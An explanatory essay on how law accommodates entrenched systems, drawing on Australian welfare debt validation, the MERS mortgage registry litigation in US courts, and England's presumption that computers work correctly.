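# How automated systems already in use change the laws meant to constrain them

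## How a system in use can change the law that governs it

Governments and companies sometimes put a system into wide use while it breaks or strains a law, and the authorities later change the law to fit the system. In Australia, for example, welfare officials calculated many people's debts by income apportionment for about thirty years. When a person's pay periods did not line up with the fortnights for which the agency paid benefits, officials spread the wages over two or more of those fortnights. Social security law did not permit this. In December 2025, the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) made the method lawful for wages earned as far back as 1 July 1991.

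An accommodation is a change in a legal rule, or in how people read or enforce it, that makes lawful or tolerable what a system in use was already doing. The term doesn't imply that the change was right or wrong. Usually the system is entrenched, meaning that so many past transactions or daily operations depend on it that removing it would be costly. Most of the relevant systems are software, but the Australian one was largely an administrative habit. The agencies attributed the error to decision-makers who had misapplied the Act, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members of parliament, *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025).

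Unwinding cost is the cost of reversing or redoing what a system has already done, such as reopening foreclosures or recalculating debts. It was large in Australia, where apportionment may have affected about 5.5 million debts, held by around 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025). Officials could identify the affected debts only by reviewing each one manually, and the government expected that recalculating them would occupy thousands of officials for many years. The average debt was 19 years old, and people had already repaid about 97% of the debts.

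Officials had stopped using the method in December 2020, five years before parliament validated it. Switching a system off therefore does not remove the burden of undoing its past decisions. In England the difficulty lies in daily operations, because prosecutors rely on computer evidence in fraud, sexual offence and driving cases. A stricter rule on that evidence would burden every new case even if nobody reopened an old one.

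### Forms of accommodation

Accommodation takes several forms, and one decision can combine them.

- A court reads an old rule to fit. A Massachusetts statute lets a "mortgagee" foreclose, that is, sell a borrower's home after a default. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Eaton v. Fed. Nat'l Mort. Ass'n* (2012), the judges read the word to include a company that holds the mortgage and acts as agent for the owner of the debt.
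- A court rules prospectively only, stating the correct rule but applying it only to future cases. The *Eaton* judges confined their reading to foreclosures in which the notice of sale went out after the judgment.
- The burden of proof moves. Before 2000, anyone relying on a computer-produced document in an English court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Courts now presume that it was, unless the other side produces evidence against it, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.
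- A warning replaces a prohibition. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend, provided that the report containing it also carried written cautions.
- A legislature validates past acts. Australia's parliament did this in November 2025 for child care subsidies, after a government computer system had applied the wrong start dates to entitlements since 2018, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.1) Bill 2026* (2026).
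- A legislature postpones or narrows a duty. The EU moved its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Colorado dropped a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before it had taken effect, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes.

Some of these changes help the system less than they first appear to. The *Eaton* judges rejected the lenders' main argument, that holding the mortgage alone was enough to foreclose. They required a link to the debt, but accepted agency as a sufficient link. Moving the burden of proof, by contrast, can help the system more than it appears to. It makes no conduct legal or illegal, but it can decide cases, because a defendant who must cast doubt on a computer's output needs some way of examining the computer. Baroness Kidron raised that problem with the justice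 minister in the House of Lords in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

### How courts, legislatures and agencies change a rule

Courts change rules by deciding disputes, so a judge cannot announce a new reading of a statute until somebody brings a case that depends on it. When the highest court of a state or country settles what a word in a statute means, lower courts must follow that reading. Other rules, known as common law, come from earlier court decisions rather than statutes, and judges can revise them. The English presumption about computers is one of these rules.

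Once a system is in wide use, it matters a great deal whether a new reading of the law applies to past transactions. The Massachusetts judges explained in *Eaton* that it usually does, because a court's interpretation usually reflects what it thinks the statute has meant since its enactment. Transactions that everyone treated as finished may then turn out to be invalid. The judges made an exception and limited their ruling to the future for several reasons. The word "mortgagee" was ambiguous, no earlier case had directly settled the point, and lawyers who certify property titles had by all accounts followed the looser reading in good faith. Massachusetts had also never required anyone to record the promissory note, the document in which the borrower promises to repay, so a buyer searching the public records could not tell whether an earlier foreclosure on the house had been valid. The judges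 did apply the new rule to Henrietta Eaton, the homeowner who had argued for it. They also noted that a court can limit a ruling to the future only if the ruling does not rest on the constitution.

A legislature can change the law for the future without a lawsuit, and in Australia it can also change it retrospectively, though governments usually justify doing so. The 2025 Act uses a legal fiction, under which a past decision "is taken never to have been" invalid merely because an official apportioned income. This changes the legal basis of the debt but not its amount, so nobody has to recalculate it.

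Legislators can also leave an earlier legal accommodation in place. In the March 2026 debate, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed but then withdrew an amendment to abolish the English presumption about computers. Lord Arbuthnot had told the House that the minister seemed determined to deal with the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run.

Agencies, the departments and offices that carry out the law, change rules in two ways. The formal way is to write rules with legal force, because a statute often leaves the detail to an official. Colorado's attorney general must do this before the state's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. In Australia, a minister set the working rules for the compensation scheme that accompanied the validation of income apportionment, through the Department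 of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme Determination 2025*.

The other way is to apply the law differently from how it is written. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits and assesses child support, realised in February 2019 that an amendment of the year before had given some parents with less than 35% of a child's care a right to payments. It kept assessing them as though they had no such right, because it expected the public to find the result "unfair and nonsensical". By March 2024 the problem could have affected around 10,000 cases, the Parliamentary Library reports. Practice differed from the statute for six years, and the ministers responsible did not hear of the decision until late 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, called the conduct unacceptable in January 2026. A bill introduced the following month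 would bring the statute into line with the practice and validate the earlier decisions.

### A test for accommodation

Four conditions separate accommodation from other legal change. Each of the cases in later sections faces the same test:

1. A rule existed before the system went into use.
2. The system broke the rule or put it under strain.
3. The rule, or its application, then changed in the system's favour.
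4. The decision-makers gave scale, reliance or unwinding cost as a reason.

Reliance here means that people arranged their affairs in the belief that the system was lawful, as buyers of foreclosed homes did.

The Australian apportionment case clearly meets the second and third conditions, but fits the first less well. Officials told a Senate committee that the unlawful practice went back to at least 1991, and that the department had not determined when or why it started. The method therefore conflicted with the Act for as long as the Act was in force, but may have predated it. The evidence for the fourth condition is good but harder to find. The Parliamentary Library observed that the explanatory memorandum, the government's official account of the bill, contained no justification for making the change retrospective. The reason appeared in a separate statement on human rights, which cited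 the "significant cost and effort" of recalculating every debt. The minister also told parliament that recalculation would divert billions of dollars from frontline services.

The fourth condition matters most, because laws often change for reasons unrelated to entrenchment, such as the old rule being bad. The child support bill shows how much correcting a bad rule can look like entrenchment from outside. An agency departed from a statute for years, and the government then asked parliament to validate what it had done. But the stated reason was that the 2018 amendment had been a drafting accident, at odds with a long-standing principle that parents with little care of a child should not receive support. Ministers would have had the same reason to repeal the amendment if the agency had obeyed it from the first day. The existing practice may have made the repeal more convenient, but the argument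 for repeal did not depend on it.

Sometimes an industry or another government pushes for the change. Colorado's 2024 AI law drew heavy industry criticism and a federal legal challenge before the legislature replaced it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, adds that the law had become a prime target of the Trump administration's effort to override state AI rules. Such pressure can defeat a law even when hardly anyone uses the product it covers. Colorado's law had not taken effect, so no system had yet broken it. In the EU, a recital (a numbered statement of reasons) in the amending regulation published by the Council of the European Union instead attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards that companies would use to comply. Both changes satisfy the third condition. Deciding whether they satisfy the fourth requires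 evidence beyond the fact that AI was spreading at the time.

A test that relies on stated reasons will miss accommodations that decision-makers don't explain. *In Defense of "Free Houses"*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that American courts protect lenders who bungle a foreclosure because judges dislike the idea of a borrower getting a free house, and that the judges rarely explain this aversion. Other reasons reach the record second-hand. Baroness Kidron told the Lords that the minister had raised "the ubiquity of computers" as a difficulty in private meetings. Her account is consistent with a UK government press release, which had said that making prosecutors prove that computers work could slow cases down.

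The opposite error is to take a stated reason at face value. In *The Paper Chase*, Levitin (2013) argues that the American housing-finance industry found existing mortgage law inconvenient, changed some of it, disregarded the rest, and expected favourable rulings because it was too big to fail. If so, lobbying and entrenchment are hard to distinguish, because an industry can create the dependence that it later asks a court to respect. Levitin also considers the rule in *Eaton* well-established law, whereas the judges found the statute ambiguous. The prospective-only limit was a concession to the industry's size if the law was clear, but protected people who had made a reasonable mistake if it was not. The judges' evidence of reliance came from the defendants and from outside groups that had filed briefs, and the court wrote that it had "no reason to reject" their account. That is weak evidence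 for so large an exception, although the gap in the public records was real.

The reasons given for a change can also be mixed. Australian officials defended apportionment by arguing that it had been a sensible way to assess income and by citing cost. The fourth condition requires only that the reasons given include scale, reliance or the cost of unwinding the system, so meeting it does not prove that entrenchment alone produced the result.

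The cases in the following sections were chosen because they are informative. Most led to a judgment, a bill or an official inquiry that recorded someone's explanation of the decision, and they include disputes in which courts ruled against the software. They cannot show how often accommodation happens, because there is little to study when an agency quietly corrects its software and nothing to study when nobody has noticed an unlawful practice. An official count would not show this either. By November 2025 Services Australia had registered 144 issues of legal non-compliance in its own work and marked 16 of them as needing legislation. Of those 16 practices, 12 were still going on. Some of the 16 may never reach parliament, and the register can include only breaches the agency has found.

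## The MERS mortgage registry in American courts

Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, Inc. (MERS) is a company whose name appears in county land records in place of the lenders that own the loans. Lenders created it in the 1990s so they could sell home loans to one another without recording each sale at a county office. They began using it before any state legislature had approved it, and by 2007 an estimated 60% of outstanding American mortgages were in its name. Foreclosures then rose sharply, and judges had to decide whether a company that had lent no money could foreclose on a home and what to do about homes that lenders had already foreclosed on and sold.

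### Notes, mortgages and county records

A home loan normally has two documents. In the promissory note, the borrower promises to repay the loan, and in the mortgage, the borrower puts up the house as security. A lender can sue on a note that has no mortgage, as on any unsecured debt, but a mortgage has little meaning without a debt to secure, as Levitin explains. Some states instead use a deed of trust, which works in much the same way except that a third party, the trustee, carries out any foreclosure sale for the lender. Lawyers call the lender under a deed of trust the beneficiary.

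The owner of a note traditionally transfers it by signing it and handing it over, and no public office keeps track of it. A mortgage goes into the county's land records, where anyone can look it up. Peterson (2010), in *Foreclosed Justice*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, explained that lenders used to record their mortgages eagerly because a lender that failed to do so could lose its priority to somebody who later bought the house or lent against it. An investor who bought a mortgage recorded the transfer, known as an assignment, for a similar reason. Counties typically charged about $35 to record a mortgage, and some spent the money on courts, schools and police.

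Standing to foreclose is a party's legal right to have the house sold. It may be unclear who has that right even when the borrower is clearly in default. Levitin writes that courts broadly agree that a party needs standing when the foreclosure begins, but disagree about what confers it. In some states a lender must go to court to foreclose. In others, including Massachusetts, it can advertise and auction the house without asking a judge, so a borrower who doubts the lender's standing has to sue.

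### One loan through three sales

Selling loans became routine with securitization, in which a bank pools many mortgages and sells investors securities that pay out the borrowers' repayments. In a typical deal, the original lender sells the loan to the bank assembling the pool, the bank sells it to a shell company called the depositor, and the depositor sells it to a trust, which issues the securities. The depositor has almost no other assets or debts and may own the loan for only an instant, but its involvement helps keep the loan away from the bank's creditors if the bank goes bankrupt.

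The table shows one such loan, first with every sale recorded at the county and then with MERS as nominee, which means MERS holds the mortgage in name on someone else's behalf.

| Event | County recording | MERS as nominee |
|---|---|---|
| Lender makes the loan | County records the lender as mortgagee and charges a fee | County records MERS as mortgagee and charges a fee |
| Lender sells to the bank | County records an assignment and charges a fee | No county entry or fee; members may update the MERS database |
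| Bank sells to the depositor | County records an assignment and charges a fee | No county entry or fee |
| Depositor sells to the trust | County records an assignment and charges a fee | No county entry or fee; the database may name the trustee |
| Borrower repays | County records a release | County records a release |
| Borrower defaults | Trust forecloses as the recorded mortgagee | MERS forecloses itself, or assigns the mortgage to whoever will foreclose |

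For a loan assigned three times, MERS eliminated three recording fees and the public entries they paid for. If each assignment cost $35, that saved $105 a loan. One pool that later came before the Massachusetts courts contained about 1,220 loans, so recording every sale at that rate would have cost roughly $128,000. Members instead paid MERS membership and transaction fees.

MERS resembled a system that Wall Street had adopted a generation earlier. In the 1960s a seller of shares had to deliver a paper certificate to the buyer, and the volume of trading overwhelmed brokers' back offices. In December 1968 they failed to complete $4.12 billion of trades on time. The securities industry responded by creating the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the certificates in a vault and tracks their owners in its own books. In October 1993 Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae, government-backed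 institutions that buy or guarantee home loans, produced a white paper on the need for an electronic mortgage registry. The mortgage industry incorporated MERS in 1995 and launched it in April 1997.

MERS had a weaker legal basis than the Depository Trust Company, on which it was modelled. Legislation sets out the Depository Trust Company's duties towards investors, and a federal regulator must approve its rules. MERS relied on private contracts and on a law firm's opinion letter that, in Levitin's account, did not analyse the law of all fifty states.

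MERS had about 50 employees of its own, but more than 20,000 employees of its member companies held titles such as vice president of MERS and signed documents in its name. Members were supposed to report changes in who serviced a loan, but MERS did not enforce this, and reporting a change of owner was voluntary. A federal judge in Massachusetts called MERS "the Wikipedia of land registration systems". The state of Delaware sued MERS and alleged that its records were wrong for 21 loans in a sample of 100. A sample that small, from one side in a lawsuit, cannot establish the national error rate, but the system had few ways to catch mistakes.

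### Agent and mortgagee at once

The standard MERS mortgage described the company both as "acting solely as a nominee" for the lender and the lender's successors and as "the mortgagee". Peterson argues that a company cannot be both the agent and the owner of the same right, and that each description causes trouble for MERS. If MERS is an agent, lenders have put one company's name into records that legislatures designed to show the real holders of interests in land. If it is the true mortgagee, it holds the mortgage while somebody else holds the note, and a line of decisions going back to the US Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. Longan* in the 1870s treats a mortgage transferred without its note as a nullity.

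The second difficulty is less serious in some states than Peterson suggests. Massachusetts courts have long allowed one party to hold the mortgage as a kind of trustee for another party who owns the note, so separating the two documents there does not destroy the mortgage. But this trustee's only duty is to hand over the mortgage when the note's owner asks for it, and it cannot foreclose on its own behalf.

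Levitin finds a further weakness in the agency theory by following the chain of sales. An agent can act only for someone who has agreed to be represented, and companies agree by joining MERS. Depositors almost never joined, because the banks regarded them as a formality, so MERS may have stopped being anyone's agent at the second sale. Even then, in Levitin's view, the mortgage would probably still bind the borrower in most states, but it might lose its priority over a second mortgage on the same house.

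### Courts that accepted MERS

Minnesota's legislature amended its recording law in 2004 so that a nominee could record assignments and other mortgage documents. Peterson notes that lenders had been using MERS in the state long before then. In *Jackson v. MERS* (2009), borrowers argued that each sale of a note was also an assignment of the mortgage, which Minnesota required lenders to record before foreclosing without a court. The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed, holding that legal title to the mortgage had stayed with MERS throughout, so there was no assignment to record and MERS could foreclose. The 2004 amendment fitted the law to an existing practice, but its timing alone does not show that legislators acted because MERS had become hard to remove.

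New York's highest court ruled in 2006 that a county clerk had to record mortgages that named MERS, but it did not settle who could foreclose. Two Florida appeals courts held in 2007 that MERS could. In one of those decisions, Judge Alan Schwartz blamed the difficulty on fitting a modern financial instrument into categories from "medieval English land law".

In *Gomes v. Countrywide* (2011), a California borrower asked the court to determine whether MERS had authority to start a foreclosure. The appeals court rejected the suit because California's rules for foreclosing without a judge did not provide for a lawsuit merely to test the foreclosing party's authority, and because the borrower had signed a deed of trust that allowed MERS to foreclose.

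The borrowers in *Cervantes v. Countrywide* claimed that naming MERS as beneficiary was fraud. A federal court in Arizona dismissed the case in 2009 because they had not explained how using MERS had changed what they owed. A federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2011, but noted that a borrower could still sue to set aside a completed sale. Neither *Gomes* nor *Cervantes* fully resolves the objection that MERS could not be both agent and mortgagee. Both decisions depended partly on who had to sue and what that person had to prove. Those requirements favour the lender wherever foreclosure happens outside court.

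### Courts that refused

*Landmark National Bank v. Kesler*, decided by the Kansas Supreme Court in 2009, concerned a house with two mortgages. The second mortgage named MERS as nominee for the lender. That loan was later sold, but the sale was never entered in the county records. When the first lender foreclosed, it notified the lender named in the second mortgage, but not MERS or the bank that had bought the loan. MERS and the bank asked the trial court to reopen the case, and it refused. The Supreme Court compared MERS's position to that of "a straw man" and held that, even if MERS was technically entitled to notice, the trial court had acted within its discretion.

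The decision attracted attention far beyond Kansas, but it did not directly decide whether MERS could foreclose. A Kansas appeals court addressed that question in 2010 in *MERS v. Graham*, ruling that MERS lacked standing where the note did not mention it, it was only a nominee, and nobody had shown that it had acquired any interest in the note.

Maine's highest court reached a similar result in *MERS v. Saunders*, also in 2010. The court read the mortgage as giving MERS only the right to record it, even though the document called MERS the "mortgagee of record." This limit had more serious consequences in 2014, in *Bank of America v. Greenleaf*. The bank had the note, and MERS had assigned it the mortgage. But MERS could transfer only the right it had, so the bank received the right to record the mortgage and no right to foreclose. Lenders elsewhere used such assignments to fix the problem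 before foreclosing, but this did not work in Maine.

In *Bain v. Metropolitan Mortgage Group* (2012), Washington's Supreme Court relied on the wording of the state's deed of trust law, which defines the beneficiary as the holder of the note or other document recording the debt. MERS did not hold the note, so it was not a lawful beneficiary and could not use the state's procedure for foreclosing without a court. Gomes had lost in California partly because of what the deed of trust said, but in Washington the parties could not replace the statutory definition by contract.

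MERS's size did not give it a general exemption. It was equally widespread at the time of all these cases, but the results differed from state to state, in large part because of local wording and procedure.

### *Ibanez*: the court refuses to protect past sales

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided two leading foreclosure cases within eighteen months. The mortgages in the first were not in MERS's name, but they had passed through the same kind of securitization chain. Antonio Ibanez borrowed $103,500 in December 2005 to buy a house in Springfield. According to U.S. Bank, the mortgage went from Rose Mortgage to Option One, then through two Lehman Brothers companies and a depositor to U.S. Bank as trustee for investors. U.S. Bank foreclosed in July 2007 and bought the house at its own auction for $94,350. The written assignment to U.S. Bank was dated September 2008, fourteen months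 after the sale.

U.S. Bank had foreclosed on Ibanez, and Wells Fargo had foreclosed on a Springfield couple the same day. The banks started the lawsuit by asking a court to declare that they owned the two houses, so they had to prove that they held the mortgages when they advertised the sales. U.S. Bank produced an unsigned 273-page offer to investors, which said that mortgages "will be" assigned to the trust, but not the trust agreement or the list of loans. Wells Fargo produced an unsigned agreement and a list with no addresses or borrowers' names.

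In *U.S. Bank Nat'l Ass'n v. Ibanez* (2011), Justice Gants wrote for a unanimous court that neither U.S. Bank nor Wells Fargo had shown a valid foreclosure. Massachusetts lets a lender sell a home without a judge's permission, so the lender must follow the statute strictly, and only the current holder of the mortgage may sell. The banks argued that lenders customarily completed assignments after the sale, and cited a standard published by the Real Estate Bar Association for Massachusetts. The court held that custom could not override the statute. It also held that a lender could not cure the defect by writing an earlier "effective date" on a late assignment, as had happened in the Wells Fargo case.

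The banks also asked the court to apply its ruling only to future foreclosures, but it refused. Gants explained that such a limit was appropriate only when judges significantly changed the common law, and these requirements were already well established. The only change, he wrote, was the banks' failure to follow them in "the rush to sell mortgage-backed securities".

Home buyers lost out as well as banks. Later in 2011 the same court held, in *Bevilacqua v. Rodriguez*, that a person who had bought a house after an invalid foreclosure did not own it. The two decisions are good evidence that a court can enforce a rule against a widespread practice, even when this unsettles transactions people had treated as finished.

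### *Eaton*: a new reading for future sales only

The second case involved MERS directly. Henrietta Eaton refinanced her Boston home in September 2007 with a $145,000 loan from BankUnited, and the mortgage named MERS as mortgagee. In April 2009 MERS assigned the mortgage to Green Tree, a loan servicer (a company that collects payments and handles defaults for a loan's owner). Nothing in the court record showed that the note was transferred with it. Eaton fell behind on her payments, and Green Tree was the highest bidder at its own foreclosure auction that November. It transferred its bid to Fannie Mae, which sued to evict her. A trial judge blocked the eviction after the companies conceded, for that hearing only, that Green Tree had not held the note.

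The companies argued that the foreclosure statute gives the power of sale to the "mortgagee", and that Eaton's mortgage called MERS the mortgagee. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court compared that statute with related ones. A section on lenders who sue for the debt left after a sale uses "holder of a mortgage note" and "mortgagee" interchangeably, and others are written as if the mortgagee is the person the borrower owes. From these statutes and nineteenth-century decisions on the purpose of a mortgage, the judges concluded that a foreclosing mortgagee must either hold the note or act for whoever does.

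The companies and their allies warned that this reading would cast doubt on every title with a foreclosure in its history. The Real Estate Bar Association, whose standard had failed to help the banks in *Ibanez*, argued that MERS made matters worse because it never held notes, so people would effectively presume that a foreclosure on a MERS mortgage had been invalid. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervised Fannie Mae and had controlled it since the financial crisis, said that applying the reading retroactively would be a "direct threat to orderly operation of the mortgage market".

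The judges accepted part of this warning and applied their reading only to future sales. If it also covered past sales, they wrote, "there may be significant difficulties in ascertaining the validity of a particular title", because the public records did not show who held the notes.

The cut-off depended on the date of the notice of sale. Suppose that two servicers foreclosed on neighbouring houses, that neither held the note or acted for its holder, and that the cases differed only in the date of the notice. If the first servicer sent its notice on 21 June 2012, the day before the judgment, the homeowner could not invalidate the sale on the ground that the servicer had no link to the debt. If the second sent its notice a week later, its sale would be void.

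The new rule applied to Eaton's own case, but the judges lifted the order blocking her eviction and sent the case back. She had alleged only "on information and belief" that Green Tree lacked the note holder's authority, which was too weak a basis for such an order. She could now demand documents from the companies and apply for the order again. The judges left open whether the foreclosure was valid, although Levitin describes the decision as holding it invalid.

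The judges also pointed to a cheap way for lenders to comply in future. For most land, a lender could file an affidavit in the registry stating that it held the note or acted for the holder, and a buyer searching the records would then find that information. The new reading therefore cost lenders little from then on. Nearly all the disruption it could have caused involved past sales, which the judges had exempted.

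Massachusetts property lawyers were certain that the exemption mattered. The Massachusetts Real Estate Law Blog's *Averting the Apocalypse* (2012), published on the day of the judgment, credited the bar association's arguments with swaying the court. A Boston Bar Association article on *Eaton v. Federal National Mortgage Association* predicted "disastrous results" from retroactive application. Both come from people whose work depends on stable titles, and neither gives the number of titles at risk.

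*Eaton* meets the test for accommodation more clearly than the other MERS rulings. Lenders had foreclosed through a system that routinely separated the mortgage from the note. The judges limited the consequences of their ruling in the lenders' favour, citing reliance and the difficulty of checking old titles. The case is weakest on the first condition, that a rule already existed, because older cases supported the rule only in general terms.

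That uncertainty also explains much of the difference from *Ibanez*. In both cases the industry pointed to its established practice, but in *Ibanez* the judges considered the law clear and the practice contrary to it. The defect in *Ibanez* was also easier to discover, because a searcher could have seen in the county records that U.S. Bank was not the recorded holder of the mortgage when it sold the house, while no search of those records would have revealed who held Eaton's note. The industry was the same size in both cases, so size alone cannot explain why the court protected past sales in only one of them.

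The court used a prospective-only ruling again three years later. In *Pinti v. Emigrant Mortgage Co., Inc* (Botsford, 2015), a lender had sold a home after sending a default notice that did not meet the terms of the mortgage. The judges declared the sale void but limited the rule to future notices, again out of concern for titles that buyers could not check. Also in 2015, the Massachusetts legislature gave former owners a deadline to challenge a foreclosure, generally three years after the lender records an affidavit of the sale. The statute left the rule in *Ibanez* in place but limited how long a past breach could threaten a title.

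### How MERS gave way

Regulators and adverse rulings also forced MERS to change. In April 2011 federal banking and housing regulators issued a consent order against it, a set of binding requirements that the company accepted without a trial. They had found that MERS did too little to oversee the people who signed documents in its name, and they required it to strengthen its management and controls.

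MERS stopped foreclosing in its own name in 2011. A new membership rule withdrew its signing officers' authority to start such foreclosures on or after 22 July. Before foreclosing, a member had to have MERS assign the mortgage to the note owner's servicer, or to another party the owner had chosen, and had to send the assignment to the county for recording. The judges in *Eaton* treated these rules as a sign that MERS itself recognised the need to connect the mortgage with the debt before a sale.

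The change ended the MERS practice that had caused the most litigation. When a loan goes into default, the county records now regain one entry, showing who is about to foreclose. The earlier sales still go unrecorded, which saves MERS's members the recording fees.

The registry has outlasted the foreclosure crisis. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced in October 2018 that it had acquired all of MERS, and it still owns it. Beyond mortgages, MERS also has a separate registry for electronic promissory notes, launched in 2004, which records who controls each note and where it is stored. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy an electronic note only if the lender has registered it there. In Massachusetts, the lack of any record of notes had been the main practical reason for protecting past foreclosures. An electronic registry can supply such a record for new loans,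 though the record is private.

### Too big to fail

In Levitin's view, the housing-finance industry counted on its size to protect it because judges would hesitate to enforce a rule that so large an industry had widely ignored. The US mortgage market was worth about $13 trillion, so judges had to choose between enforcing the rule, which risked economic chaos, and ignoring it for the sake of stability. Levitin argues that judges usually look for a way to avoid this choice. They can treat a lender's missing paperwork as an isolated mistake, decide a case without saying which system of ownership governs, or dismiss a foreclosure for lack of standing but let the lender correct its documents and start again. The most explicit example of such avoidance is *Eaton*, which openly exempted past sales.

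This account fits the remedies better than the rulings on the law. Courts in Kansas, Maine and Washington ruled against MERS despite its market share, and *Ibanez* went against two large banks while the housing market was still weak. But a bank that lost on standing could often try again, because the borrower still owed the money. Judges had less need to bend a rule when enforcing it would only delay a foreclosure. Completed sales carried more risk because a ruling could take a house away from a later buyer, and the Massachusetts court hesitated over them.

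The claim that lenders counted on being rescued is harder to establish, and Levitin also offers a simpler explanation for their conduct. Foreclosures had been rare before 2007 and borrowers seldom contested them, so faulty paperwork had few consequences. The lawyers who designed securitizations worked at different firms from those who handled foreclosures, and earned their fees whether or not anyone could later enforce the mortgages. On this account, the banks were careless about a cost that would fall on somebody else, and need not have expected a rescue. Justice Cordy's separate opinion in *Ibanez*, which criticised the banks for "utter carelessness", fits this explanation at least as well.

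Defenders of MERS reply that the old recording system deserved to be replaced. *Foreclosures and the Failure of the American Land Title Recording System* (Marsh, 2011) supplies much of the evidence. The United States had more than 3,000 local recording systems, with rules that varied from state to state. Their indexes followed methods that the Massachusetts Bay Colony had introduced in 1640, and many offices had simply copied them onto computers. A clerk who misspelled a surname could make a document impossible to find. Courts have held that a wrongly indexed document does not bind later buyers, and the owner of the lost interest could not recover damages from the clerk's office.

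Marsh, however, wanted a public national system, and did not conclude that lenders were right to build a private one. She argued that lenders who had kept using the county records could have proved their standing with a chain of recorded assignments. When she searched the MERS website for the mortgage on her own home, she found nothing. Her proposal would not have solved the problem in *Eaton* either, because it covered land records but not promissory notes.

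Lenders' motives were also mixed. Peterson cites a study that mortgage bankers commissioned to find out how much they could save in county fees. Wall Street had faced an equally outdated paper system in the 1960s, and legislation and regulation gave its replacement a proper legal basis. Minnesota's 2004 amendment shows that a state legislature could do something similar for MERS. The age of the recording laws was therefore a good reason to change them, but it did not excuse lenders for failing to ask a legislature first.

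A second reply is that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. Cordy noted that nobody disputed the defaults in *Ibanez*, and saw no apparent unfairness to the borrowers. Levitin accepts that the borrowers have usually defaulted, and that delay does harm. A borrower may live in the house for free while the parties argue over who can foreclose, and an abandoned house may stay empty.

But the loan agreement allows a sale only through the legal procedure, and Levitin argues that borrowers pay for this protection. Studies have found that the price and availability of mortgages vary with how well a state protects borrowers in foreclosure. A court that relaxes the procedure afterwards gives the lender a benefit that was not part of the agreement. A borrower in default can also use the lender's need to comply to negotiate lower payments or gain time to move. And the procedure protects against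 the wrong company taking the house, a real risk when a dishonest lender can sell the same loan twice.

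## The presumption in English law that computers work correctly

The banks in *Ibanez* lost because the burden of proof was on them. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's output had a comparable burden. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required them to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, a public body that reviews the law and recommends reforms, and since 2000 courts have presumed that computers work correctly. In 1999 the Post Office was also installing Horizon, a faulty accounting system. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2025) reports that courts relied on Horizon's data to convict more than 900 people of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

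### What section 69 required

Section 69 covered any statement in a document that a computer had produced, such as a till roll or a bank record. A criminal court could not admit the document as evidence of what it stated unless the party relying on it met the following conditions, which Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69*, reproduces:

- There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
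- The computer had been operating properly at all relevant times, or any fault had not affected the document's production or accuracy.
- The party had complied with any further conditions in the rules of court.

This reversed an older common-law rule. Courts had presumed that mechanical instruments were in order unless somebody produced evidence to the contrary (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*).

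Judges soon made section 69 easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1992) the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective with no technical training vouch for a shop's tills. Lord Griffiths said it would "very rarely be necessary to call an expert". In *DPP v McKeown* (1997) the clock on a breath-testing machine was wrong, but the Lords admitted the reading because the error had not affected how the machine processed its information. Lord Hoffmann called the section's purpose "a relatively modest one". A prosecutor had to show that the computer had worked, and the jury or magistrates would decide whether its output was accurate.

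Christie concludes that *Shephard* made section 69 ineffective as a safeguard. In *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, Marshall (2020) considers the requirement of proper operation a "considerable imposition" on anyone relying on computer evidence. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote shortly before the repeal that many if not most defence victories in computer cases had depended on section 69. He gave the example of a police officer named Munden, who was charged with attempted deception after telling his bank that money had disappeared from his account. On appeal the prosecution had to drop the charge because the bank would not supply evidence to support its records.

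These views are largely compatible. A prosecutor could easily satisfy section 69 when nobody contested the computer's output, but a determined defendant could use the section to demand evidence that the computer's owner did not want to give.

### Why the Law Commission recommended repeal

The Home Secretary asked the Law Commission to review the rules on hearsay evidence in 1994. It published a consultation paper in 1995 and a final report in 1997, which listed five problems with section 69:

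1. The section did not address the main causes of error. Most computer errors, in the Commission's view, were either obvious at once or came from wrong data that somebody had entered.
2. Advances in technology made compliance harder. The report quoted a warning that it was becoming "increasingly impractical to examine (and therefore certify) all the intricacies of computer operation".
3. A person who had merely received a computer-produced document might know nothing about the computer, while the opponent might know a great deal.
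4. The section applied to a document straight from a computer, but not to the opinion of an expert who had relied on one.
5. A lower court in *McKeown* had excluded the breath test because it read the section too strictly. The House of Lords had cured this problem by the time of the final report.

Organisations that used computer evidence also wanted the section repealed without a replacement. Christie lists submissions asking for this from the Post Office, the Inland Revenue, BT, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Department of Trade and Industry, all sent between July and November 1995. Repeal would save work for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, and for the Post Office, which prosecuted its own cases.

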